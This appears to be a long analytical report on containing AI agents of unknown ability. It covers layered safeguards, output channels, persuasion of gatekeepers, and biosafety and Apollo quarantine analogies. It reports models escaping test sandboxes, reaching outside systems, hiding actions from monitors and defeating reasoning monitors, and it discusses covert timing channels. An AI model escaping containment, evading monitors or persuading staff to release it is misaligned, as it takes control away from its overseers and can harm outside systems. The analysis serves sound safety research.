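Suppose the invoice agent can cause a large loss only if three layers all fail: the sandbox, the bank's cap, and a clerk's comparison of the bank statement with the orders. If each fails once in 100 trials, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million trials. Now suppose that once in 1,000 trials a shared cause defeats all three, such as the theft of an administrator password that controls every layer. The probability that all three fail rises to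 about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth layer that the same password opens would barely change this, but making the theft half as likely would cut the risk almost in half. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises in real systems whenever a shared cause is more likely than separate failures happening together.

A shared supplier can contribute to containment failures at more than one company. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built, and OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the public internet during tests by Irregular that were meant to be isolated. The two rivals had therefore been depending on the same firm's precautions. Services that many systems use can also be a shared cause of failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed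 potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments.

One layer's failure can also cause the next to fail. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff, who were the backup, had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, and somebody shut it down by hand only about two and a half hours later.

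OpenAI then built a central stopping system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the stopping system itself goes down. According to NDTV, the system doesn't rely on the research job obeying the instruction to stop. It would probably be harder for a very able model to defeat than a shutdown command sent to the model's own environment, but somebody still has to decide to intervene.

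For an owner who doesn't know what the agent can do, the most important shared cause of failure is the agent's ability. Suppose there are three layers of containment. There is a 99% chance that the agent is ordinary, in which case each layer fails once in 1,000 trials, and a 1% chance that it is extremely able, in which case each layer fails half the time. The risk that all three fail is about 1% × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 800. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates, about 0.6% each, would wrongly put it at about one in 4.7 million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the agent is more able than expected, and a fourth layer of the same sort would only halve it.

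A layer reduces the risk much more if a more capable agent is no more likely to get past it. If one of the three layers fails once in 1,000 trials regardless of the agent's abilities, the risk falls from one in 800 to about one in 400,000. Using layers that take different skills to defeat can also help, since an agent might be good at hacking but bad at persuasion. That probably works less well for AI systems than for human criminals, because a general-purpose model's skills tend to improve together.

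Monitoring has the same weakness when it relies on what the model writes. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But new monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident with the harmful software, because they accepted the same bad argument that had overcome the model's own restraint, that the environment was a simulation.

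OpenAI also replayed its July incident with its new monitoring in place. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that incident in detail, so this encouraging result is weaker evidence about how the system would handle a new kind of escape. An agent may also be able to avoid monitoring altogether. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

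### Testing the boundary with the strongest models

The most direct way to estimate F is to let very able models try to escape. OpenAI does this continually, and did it on a large scale before it resumed frontier training on 1 October. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors, but they did escape from virtual machines and discover previously unknown software flaws. One flaw was in a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences, and such tests are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

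That summary is a narrower claim than "no way out". Escape routes could still exist if they are difficult to exploit or if the monitors would notice them, so the claim depends on the monitoring as well as the barrier.

Testing a model against the actual barrier has an advantage over judging the barrier from general capability tests, which leave people to guess how a score in programming translates into a chance of escape. If a model has an ability that nobody has thought to name, and that ability helps it get out, the test can reveal it. Containment therefore makes unknown abilities easier to study, because it reduces a long list of questions about what the model can do to the question of whether it can cross the boundary.

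As with other tests, a model's failure to escape is only limited evidence that it can't. Even 1,000 failed attempts in a row would not rule out a success rate of 0.2%, or 20 escapes in 10,000 attempts. The model also might not have tried its hardest.

Testing containment is harder for models still in training, where developers need it most, because those models may end up more capable than any finished model available to test the barrier. Developers could test it with versions of the new model saved during training, but an untested system would then be practising escape while the barrier might not hold it.

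Testers can allow for some growth in ability by giving the older model advantages that the new one won't have, such as design documents, hints and extra computing time. If the older model still can't escape, a somewhat more capable model without this help probably can't either. But it is hard to say how much extra ability the design documents are equivalent to, and so how large a jump between models the test allows for.

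OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that its safeguards will therefore get stronger as models become more capable. That seems plausible as long as the defenders have models about as strong as the one they are containing, and time to fix the flaws those models find. But the barrier would then depend on how capable and trustworthy the defending models are, so developers would need to know more about those models, even if they could know less about the one being contained.

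### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment has a mathematical limit. Their argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict the program's own behaviour and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

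Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, in a way that does no harm, and does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. The procedure would therefore reveal whether T finishes, for any T. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

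In the paper, "containment" means something close to this procedure, an algorithm that works out whether a program would do harm and stops it if so. That algorithm has to predict what the program will do, but the invoice agent's payment cap doesn't. Suppose the agent runs a calculation that may or may not end, and tries to empty the account if it does. The theorem means that no general method can determine, for every such calculation, whether the agent will try. But the bank will refuse the 21st payment either way. The proof needs a harmful action for the new program to carry out in step 2, and a restriction on access can remove that action or limit its damage. The owner still has to choose the right restriction and make sure it holds, but the theorem doesn't rule out either.

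The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but it allows one that approves only the programs it can verify and refuses the rest. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle somebody could check what it will do. This is little help in practice, because a machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

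Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, and that restricted environments are at best a temporary measure. The paper deliberately focuses on what Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If ability has no ceiling, barriers that weaken as ability grows will probably fail eventually, and this argument doesn't depend on the halting problem. But it doesn't prove that every boundary would fail. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that." The claim that no boundary could hold a superintelligence is closer to the second. Alfonseca and colleagues do have a proof, but it concerns prediction.

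The theorem does matter for restrictions that require judging what a program will do. For example, the owner of a coding agent might want it to run only harmless programs, but no checker can correctly judge every program the agent could write. The owner could instead allow any program to run for up to a minute with no network connection, which a computer can enforce without understanding the program. Or the owner could use a cautious checker that refuses whatever it can't verify, and accept that it will also block some harmless programs the agent needs.

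## Can a contained system still be useful?

An invoice agent with no access to a mailbox, ledger or bank connection could not lose the company any money, but it could not pay any invoices either. Containment is only worth having if the agent can still do some useful work, and the access it needs for that work may also let it cause harm.

### Safe but useless

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would be safe but useless if developers buried its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But people build advanced AI because they want it to cure diseases and invent technology. Asking it for an invention gives it a very wide channel of influence, because the inventor decides what people will build.

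The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He considered keeping AI systems in "leakproof" simulated worlds, where no information about the real world gets in and none about the systems gets out. Keeping information from getting in is useful, because a system that has never heard of human beings would struggle to manipulate them. But people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and as soon as they do, the systems inside are affecting them. Chalmers therefore thought a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, though he still favoured simulated worlds as a place to start.

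An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, in words. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle would probably be safer than a system free to act for itself, but would still be dangerous. People can act on its answers, and a clever enough system might choose those answers to influence them.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. If its developers hope to get miraculous technology through her, she will have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. Alice can be perfectly loyal to the developers and still carry out a harmful plan because she can't tell it from a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake this argument for a claim about manipulation. They do think a sufficiently smart AI could persuade a suspicious gatekeeper, but the argument holds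 even if the AI never tries to.

How much this matters depends on what Alice can check. If she asks for the factors of a large number, she can check the answer by multiplying them together, without trusting the system. If she asks for a new machine, Yudkowsky and Soares think checking it would be about as hopeless as checking a device built by aliens who had a strong reason to trick her. The invoice agent's work is much closer to the first case, because a clerk can compare a proposed payment with the order in a minute or two.

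An agent with a payment cap affects the world every day, yet the direct loss it can cause is limited. The conclusion that an AI cannot affect the world enough to be useful without losing the safety of containment is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing for inventions, because nobody knows how to cap the harm that an unfamiliar machine could do.

### Four bits a day

An owner can contain a system and still get some use from it by making its output very narrow. Suppose an agent can only choose one of 16 options each day. Each choice carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a year of choices carries 4 × 365 = 1,460 bits. A more capable agent couldn't exceed this limit, because it comes from the number of options.

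A written report carries far more information. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A 2,000-word report has about 12,000 characters, so it carries roughly 12,000 bits. If the agent can instead write any sequence of the 95 characters on a keyboard, each character carries up to 6.6 bits, and the report up to about 79,000.

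| Output | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One choice among 16 | 4 bits |
| One choice among 16, delivered at any second of an eight-hour day | About 19 bits |
| One choice among 16 every day for a year | 1,460 bits |
| One report of 2,000 words in ordinary English | About 12,000 bits |
| One report of the same length in any characters | About 79,000 bits |

A single report can therefore carry as much information as eight years of daily choices, or 54 years if the agent can type without restriction. Images can carry even more, and Babcock and colleagues warn that a system asked for them might hide messages in them, or data that exploits a flaw in the software that displays them.

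The second row is a covert channel. An eight-hour working day has 28,800 seconds, so the time the answer arrives can carry almost 15 bits, more than the answer itself. The owner can close this channel by releasing every answer at noon.

Even 1,460 bits is enough to leak some secrets. Many systems protect data with a 128-bit key, and an agent that knew one could pass it to an accomplice through its choices over 32 days. But the more serious problem is that counting bits doesn't measure what people do in response, since a single bit can tell an army whether to attack.

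A narrow channel limits how far an agent can raise the risk of disaster above that of a random choice. Suppose the owner picked one of the 16 options at random, and let q be the chance that acting on it would lead to disaster. An agent that picks deliberately can raise this chance to 16q at most, because even the worst option already had a one in 16 chance of being picked. With k bits, the multiplier is 2^k. If one of 16 possible suppliers is a fraud that would ruin the company, a random choice ruins it 6% of the time, but a hostile agent could use its four bits to ruin it every time.

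The same bound applies to the benefits. If a randomly picked chemical has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a cure, an agent that chooses among 16 such chemicals can't raise the chance above 16 in a billion. That choice conveys only four bits, so it is of real help only if people have already narrowed the problem down to a few good candidates. If the agent can write a report instead, the bound on how much it can multiply the chance rises to 2^12,000 or more, which is too large to limit either benefit or harm.

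The agent can provide benefit without equal risk if people check all 16 options beforehand and remove any that could do serious harm. Then q falls to zero, and so does 16q. The agent can still be useful because people don't have to know which of the remaining options is best. This works wherever it is easier to tell that an option is safe than to tell that it is the best one, as it is for a hospital choosing among 16 approved drugs but not for an engineer asking for a new kind of reactor.

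The owner also has to consider choices in combination. Suppose the agent decides each day which of 16 invoices to pay last. No single choice matters much, but if the agent puts the same supplier last for 30 days in a row, the supplier may stop delivering. The owner could prevent this with a rule that no supplier can come last twice in a week, but only if they foresee the problem.

### People as a resource

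Most owners will want more than a daily choice among 16 options, and most alternatives involve somebody reading the agent's text. That puts anything the reader can do within the agent's reach. The clerk who answers the invoice agent's queries may also have a company card, a key to the building and a good relationship with the finance director, but an inventory of the agent's permissions would list only "may send queries to the clerk".

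People in this position may follow advice they can't evaluate, as Alice does, or the system may persuade them to do something they know they shouldn't. Better checks help with the first problem. The second depends a lot on how persuasive AI systems are.

The best-known evidence comes from role-played games in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky recounts one game, played by private text chat, in which the gatekeeper gave in even though it meant losing $20. He says he used no trick, such as offering the gatekeeper $21 to concede.

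The games have serious weaknesses as evidence, starting with how few there were. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that after two early wins he played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The players never published the transcripts, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. The gatekeepers were volunteers who found the question interesting, and they knew that nothing would really escape. Someone guarding a real system would have much more reason to refuse, but would also have more hours in which to be worn down and fewer reminders that the point of the conversation was persuasion. Still, the three wins in five games show at least that someone who has resolved to refuse can give in.

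An agent may be more persuasive than anyone the clerk has dealt with, so the clerk's practice at resisting other people, which might lead an owner to trust the clerk, may not be enough. Repeated requests would add to the risk. Suppose a skilled person could get the clerk to approve one improper request in 1,000, and an agent could get three approved. After 1,000 requests, the person would have a 63% chance of at least one success and the agent a 95% chance. A limit of a few queries a week would lower both chances.

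The owner can also limit what the clerk can do. If the clerk who reads the queries can't approve suppliers or make payments, persuading the clerk doesn't give the agent either power. This applies least privilege to a person, and it doesn't require an estimate of how persuasive the agent is. The protection is incomplete because the clerk can talk to colleagues, who have powers of their own. The company also now needs a second person to act on the queries.

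### What containment costs

Babcock and colleagues thought that earlier proposals for containing very intelligent systems were too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt. They asked whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk, and sorted containment into three levels by how much it would burden the developer. The invoice agent's owner could choose among similar levels.

| Level | Cost, according to Babcock and colleagues | A version for the invoice agent | What the company gives up |
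|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of developing and using a software library | A separate service holds the bank key, and staff can reach an off switch | Almost nothing |
| Medium | Noticeably worse performance or harder development | Fixed payment references and five queries a week | Unusual invoices wait longer |
| Heavy | Severe damage to performance, development or usefulness | One choice among 16 each day | Nearly all the work the agent was meant to do |

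The great advantage of heavy measures is that researchers may be able to prove they work against particular weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted more research on them as a "gold standard", but also noted that nobody seemed to have studied which lighter measures were most effective.

Millions of people already use contained systems without much inconvenience. ChatGPT can write and run programs in a sandbox, and Willison (2026) found by experiment that those programs can't connect freely to the internet. A completely closed sandbox would have been much less useful, so the programs can still install standard software packages through an internal service that OpenAI curates, and a separate tool can download files from some public addresses. Someone who wants a chart of last year's invoices will probably never notice the restriction.

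Some contributors to online AI safety forums argue that boxing is easier than most people think and barely reduces performance. They focus on limiting what gets into the box. Developers would first remove the clock, the network functions and every source of randomness, so that the program always does the same thing with the same data. Only accidents could then influence it from outside, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and a system can't learn about the world from pure noise. Developers would then train it only on data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physics and no human beings. However able the program became, they argue, it would know nothing about people, including how to manipulate them.

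Critics in the same discussions found some small leaks. A system can learn a little about how the computer stores numbers from a flipped bit, and something about whoever chose its problems even if those problems are abstract mathematics. These leaks seem minor next to the loss of useful work. A system needs no facts about the world to do pure mathematics, but it needs a great deal of chemistry and mammalian biology to look for a cancer treatment, and it would have to know how today's factories and compilers work to design a faster processor. If a rival's system can do all of these tasks and the boxed one can do only the first, boxing greatly limits performance, even if the boxed system is just as good at mathematics.

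The proposal also can't help the invoice agent's owner. The agent can read invoices because its underlying model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and filtering out everything that writing implies about people would be extremely hard. The forum case is fairly good, though, for a system that only proves theorems. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people could use the result without trusting the system that wrote it.

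### Training on a saved copy of the web

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that developers won't box their systems even if they could, because an AI with access to email and the web earns more money. Until recently, the industry's behaviour fitted this claim well. But in October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, after several incidents in which its models had reached outside systems.

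OpenAI justified the policy by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and internet security. In other words, the company can't yet be sure that a model in training will behave, that anyone will notice in time if it doesn't, or that other people's websites could withstand it. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, but says it also gives a capable, misaligned agent a chance to affect systems beyond the company's control.

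The saved copy of the web lets a model search, follow links and practise filling in forms without sending anything to real websites. According to Engadget, agents in training keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, and OpenAI says that live access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. This answers the dilemma for one kind of work, because most of what a model needs from the web during training is practice, and practising on a copy may be nearly as good as practising on the live web.

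Infocom points out that nobody yet knows whether saved pages and simulations will train models as well as the open internet does. A saved copy goes out of date, and it can't include real people's reactions to what an agent does.

The policy has other drawbacks. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company then used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its own models attack the new barriers.

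Shortly before the announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the more drastic measure of cutting AI data centres off from the internet. He told *Fortune*, as UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports, that this would mean placing research teams inside the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden, especially for a company that took it on alone. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI had made a related point in September, saying that training runs need many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments in which they take place.

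OpenAI avoided most of the drawbacks that worried Adler by isolating its models but not its buildings, so its researchers can still work from elsewhere. But this barrier is weaker than the one Adler described. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. In Babcock's terms, OpenAI chose medium rather than heavy containment. That choice left links open for metrics, logging and authentication, and OpenAI's own agents found flaws in them.

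TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, which somewhat weakens Adler's point about acting alone. But a competitor that kept live access might still train better agents more cheaply. Engadget notes that OpenAI will keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that it hasn't explained which safeguards would be enough.

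Training is also the easiest stage at which to give up outside access, because it only has to produce a model, whereas customers need the model to act in the world. An agent can practice paying invoices with imaginary suppliers and a simulated bank, but the company that uses it needs its real suppliers paid. OpenAI says that it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that the model's alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access in deployment. The saved copy of the web therefore postpones the dilemma until release, and how much the delay helps depends on how much developers learn from studying the model before then.

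### Released weights

All of these measures depend on somebody controlling the computer that runs the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. They then can't restrict the network access, credentials or tools of copies running on other people's machines, and they can't recall those copies if somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later.

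Publishing weights can make containment easier for a careful user. The invoice agent's owner could run a published model on the company's own computer, with no connection to any AI supplier, and be sure that nobody would replace it with a more capable version without notice. But a fraudster can download the same file, connect it to any system, and train it further to remove any safeguards against helping with crime.

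Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing some of its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. In the following months, other companies released open-weight models that OpenAI described as only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability. If that gap persists, a developer that contains a model because nobody knows what it can do will gain a few months before people elsewhere are running similar models without limits.

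Barriers around the things worth protecting still work against a released model. The bank's cap applies to the company's account, so it places the same limit on the invoice agent and on a stranger's agent that has stolen its login. The bank can enforce the cap without knowing which model is sending the payments. Other targets, such as a hospital's records or a small firm's website, need their own barriers, and the people responsible for those targets have to build them without any say over who runs the model or what it can reach.

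## Have other fields contained what they did not understand?

Laboratories handle viruses that nobody has fully characterised, and from 1969 to 1971 NASA quarantined astronauts and Moon rocks without knowing whether anything lived on the Moon. In both cases people built barriers before they fully understood what they were containing, as an owner would if they contained the invoice agent without testing it. But they still had to know some things to build those barriers.

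### Four levels of laboratory

Most US laboratories follow *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a safety manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes with the National Institutes of Health. It is written as advice, not regulation. Its core principle is that each laboratory should assess the risk of its own work, because no single document could cover every combination of hazards and precautions. The manual describes four biosafety levels.

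| Level | Agents it suits | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-characterised microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Open benches, hand-washing, trained staff |
| 2 | Agents of human disease that mainly threaten staff through cuts, splashes or swallowing | Limited access, cabinets for work that might splash or spray |
| 3 | Agents that can spread through the air and may kill, such as the 1918 influenza virus | Controlled access, decontamination of all waste, air that flows inward |
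| 4 | Exotic, life-threatening agents that may spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full suits with their own air supply |

The lowest biosafety level requires the most knowledge about the microbe. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* reserves level 1 for "well characterized agents", so a laboratory that knows nothing about a microbe can't put it on an open bench. Once staff learn that it is harmless, they can remove some of the barriers.

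The right level also depends on what people do with the microbe. The manual's *Agent Summary Statements* chapter recommends level 2 for starting an anthrax culture from a patient's sample, but level 3 for large quantities or for work likely to put spores into the air. People doing the level 3 work are more likely to inhale the bacterium. Without treatment, inhaled anthrax kills 80% or more of patients, compared with about 20% for anthrax caught through the skin.

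### Choosing a level for an unknown microbe

When nobody has studied a microbe, labs usually start from its relatives to decide how to contain it. Florida State University's *BSL-4* restates the rule for the most dangerous group. Staff should handle a microbe at level 4, the strictest level, if it has a "close or identical antigenic relationship" to one that already belongs there, which roughly means that the immune system would recognise the two as similar. They don't have to show first that the new microbe is dangerous. Once they have enough data, they may keep it at level 4 or move it down.

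Uncertainty doesn't always lead to level 4, however. Many known viruses seem to infect only insects and similar animals. Scientists haven't studied most of these well enough to confirm that they can't infect people, and may not know what would happen if someone inhaled one. The manual still places them all in the second-lowest of four risk groups, because the few that scientists have characterised belong there. For altered influenza viruses, it advises a higher level of containment when there isn't enough data to assess the risk.

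NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from August 2026, would require researchers to have NIH set a level for any new agent for which the manual gives none before they start work on it. The draft warns that an agent's absence from the lists doesn't imply that it is low-risk. Reviewers of an organism built from several sources would first assume that every genetic sequence works as it did in its original host, and then ask whether the combination could be worse than any of its parts.

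The owner of the invoice agent could borrow this approach by assuming that a new model can do everything its predecessors could and that its tools may be more dangerous together. But predecessors are a weaker guide for AI, because developers usually build a new model to be more capable than the last one, whereas a newly discovered virus has no particular reason to be worse than the rest of its family. The older models therefore suggest a minimum for what the new one can do, but the owner needs a maximum.

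### Routes into the body

Laboratories can tolerate this much ignorance because a microbe has few ways to infect anyone. Staff can inhale it, swallow it, get it in their eyes, nose or mouth, or take it in through broken skin, a needle or an animal bite. Virologists knew these routes long before they discovered most of the viruses they now store. Each precaution blocks one or more of the routes, and most work the same way whatever disease the microbe causes.

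Manufacturers rate high-efficiency air filters by their performance on particles about 0.3 micrometres across, which are roughly the hardest to catch. A filter that stops 99.97% of those particles stops an even larger share of bigger and smaller ones. The rating therefore applies to microbes that nobody has discovered, much as the bank's cap applies to abilities that nobody has tested.

The filter only helps if the microbe is behind it, so again it matters whether staff know what they are handling. According to the *Agent Summary Statements*, many laboratory infections with *Brucella*, a bacterium that people usually catch from livestock, appear to result from staff mishandling or misidentifying it. In one episode, staff at various laboratories mishandled a sample sent to test their skills, exposing 916 people to a vaccine strain that can cause illness. Tumours can also carry a virus called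 LCMV without any obvious sign. Staff who transplant an infected tumour into an animal may believe the tissue is harmless and choose their precautions accordingly.

These accidents show the danger of false confidence more than of ignorance. A worker who knows they don't understand a sample can take it to a stricter laboratory, but one who wrongly thinks it is harmless has no reason to. An owner who has tested the invoice agent and found nothing alarming could make the same mistake.

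### Quarantine for the Moon

NASA's planners knew even less than a virologist with a new virus, because they had no known relatives of a lunar microbe to compare it with. At a conference in 1964, scientists and officials discussed two dangers. The first was that a lunar microbe might cause a disease to which no human had immunity, much as measles and smallpox had struck people without immunity when Europeans carried them to other continents. The second was that an organism that was harmless on the Moon might multiply in the much gentler conditions on Earth and crowd out other life.

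They thought lunar life unlikely, but considered the possible harm too great to ignore. According to Deccan Herald, they agreed that quarantine was necessary and that it would probably fail. At best, they hoped it would serve as a stopgap, delaying a microbe's escape until scientists had developed a countermeasure.

The plan covered the routes a microbe might take out of the spacecraft. After splashdown in the Pacific, a crane would lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier. The astronauts would walk through a tunnel into a converted travel trailer, which would take them to the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. They would stay in isolation until three weeks after leaving the Moon, while technicians exposed more than 100 species of plants and animals to lunar dust. Technicians leaving the laboratory had to undress, shower and walk under ultraviolet light.

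The laboratory had to protect the samples as well as the planet, and these aims conflicted. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean, while biologists wanted lower pressure so that air would flow in and keep any microbes from escaping. The laboratory used lower pressure, which made contamination of the samples more likely. In 1970, it found a common human bacterium inside a camera that Apollo 12 had brought back from an old lunar probe. Scientists concluded that the bacterium had survived on the Moon for more than two years, but it may have come from the people examining the camera.

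NASA's planners designed the barriers to stop the plague bacterium because it was so deadly. An inspector, John Hodge, suggested testing the laboratory with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which spreads easily through the air, survives harsh conditions and can infect someone with fewer than ten cells. That was a better choice, because whether a barrier holds depends on how well the microbe can escape and survive, not on how deadly it is. NASA rejected the test because a leak could have made thousands of people ill just before the first landing.

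### Openings that NASA knew about

Before launch, NASA gave up the most important barrier, a sealed capsule. Its officials feared that the astronauts might suffocate in it, or drown if it sank. So they let the capsule vent air on the way down, and had the crew open the hatch at sea and put on isolation suits that divers threw in. The astronauts later found seawater in the suits, so the suits probably leaked.

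In 1965, a NASA official wrote that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination, even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule. *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (National Academies, 2002) says that the Apollo programme's momentum and President Kennedy's deadline later forced the committee in charge of quarantine to accept "halfway measures", and that the splashdown procedure could have contaminated both the atmosphere and the ocean.

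The emergency rules left another gap in the quarantine. If an astronaut fell seriously ill, staff would break quarantine and take the patient to hospital. A severe lunar infection would therefore have been a reason to break the quarantine meant to contain it.

The laboratory was unreliable. In a rehearsal in March 1969, containment failed in every test room. After Apollo 11 returned that July, gloves tore, drains overflowed and a sterilising machine sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Deccan Herald reports that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in those weeks and had to join the quarantine, mostly without the public's knowledge.

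Degroot (2023), an environmental historian, wrote the fullest history of these failures, published in *Isis*. It concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in IFLScience). Degroot thinks the microbes most likely to have evolved on the Moon would probably have infected the astronauts, reached the Pacific and escaped from the laboratory.

The records are strong evidence that the barriers leaked. It is much less certain that a lunar microbe would have caused harm, because it might have died in seawater or been unable to infect anything on Earth. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, told reporters that "we would have been toast", but he was assuming that the organisms could reproduce in the ocean.

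NASA knew that air, water, dust and sick astronauts could carry a microbe out of containment. More knowledge of lunar life wouldn't have closed these openings, because NASA accepted some of the risk for the sake of the crew and the schedule. OpenAI made a similar choice when it kept a few outside connections for monitoring and testing its models.

Some parts of the plan did depend on facts about the unknown organism, which planners had to assume when they couldn't learn them. A three-week quarantine works only for diseases that cause symptoms within three weeks, and leprosy takes about five years on average. The tests on plants and animals could detect only microbes that affected one of the species chosen.

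The quarantine ended once scientists had better evidence. Scientific American reports that NASA isolated the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 for 21 days, but stopped from Apollo 15 onwards. *Should the Moon Be Quarantined?* says samples from the first two landings had by then indicated a lifeless Moon. Under the laboratory rule, barriers also start strict and become lighter when the data allow. For Mars, where life is more plausible, some people want containment much farther away. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a proposal to put the laboratory on the Moon.

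### Knowing the routes and knowing the thing

In both fields, people could contain something they knew very little about, as long as they knew how it might get out. The comparison with an AI agent depends on whether its escape routes are equally easy to list.

| | New virus in a laboratory | Possible lunar microbe | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people don't know beforehand | How easily it spreads and how much harm it does | Whether it exists | Some of its abilities |
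| Main routes out | Air, skin, needles, animals, waste | Cabin air, seawater, dust, the crew | Permitted connections, software flaws, people who act on its messages |
| Can it look for other routes? | No | No | Possibly |

A microbe goes wherever air, liquid or an infected body carries it. Suppose a laboratory has sealed all but one of its 100 possible openings. If each stray microbe reaches one opening at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 gets out. An AI agent that tries each opening in turn will find the gap within 100 attempts. After that, about one of the next 100 microbes will escape, but the AI agent can use the same gap every time and tell other agents where it is, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

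Microbes do evolve, as Thompson's circuits did, but selection in a laboratory flask favours viruses that grow well in the flask and doesn't reward escape. A virus that gets through a filter leaves the laboratory, so its escape doesn't benefit the viruses still inside.

An AI agent may also be able to create an opening by persuading people to let it out, which a microbe cannot do. The Apollo planners left several openings in their quarantine without being asked. If the people running a system will relax its barriers for the sake of safety or a deadline, an agent that can write a persuasive message could take advantage of that.

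People have borrowed ideas from biosafety despite these differences. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels for AI on the four laboratory levels. A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, proposes that US officials assemble experts to write a similar manual for AI, and that developers contain dangerous systems instead of putting them on the market. The manual would be harder to write for AI. The biosafety manual, as the same post notes, assesses particular known agents in detail, and its writers could draw on decades of recorded laboratory infections.

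David Manheim, who has worked on both biological and AI risk, rejected the broader comparison in 2024, calling biological risk an unhelpful analogy for AI risk. Degroot compares the Apollo programme with AI on a different point, and sees in both a tendency to neglect unlikely catastrophes in favour of smaller, likelier problems. This is a criticism of the people in charge, and it would apply whether or not an AI system behaves like a microbe.

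The biosafety approach suits an invoice agent restricted to a few fixed fields better than a coding agent, whose routes out are much harder to list.

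## Do developers and regulators treat containment as a substitute?

The owner of the invoice agent can set its limits without asking permission, but developers of frontier models have published rules for themselves, and lawmakers in Europe and California have added more. None of these rules lets a developer stop measuring a model's abilities because the sandbox is strong. But developers rely on containment most when they know least about a model, and they have begun to assume that a model has abilities their tests can't rule out.

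### Reviews at three stages

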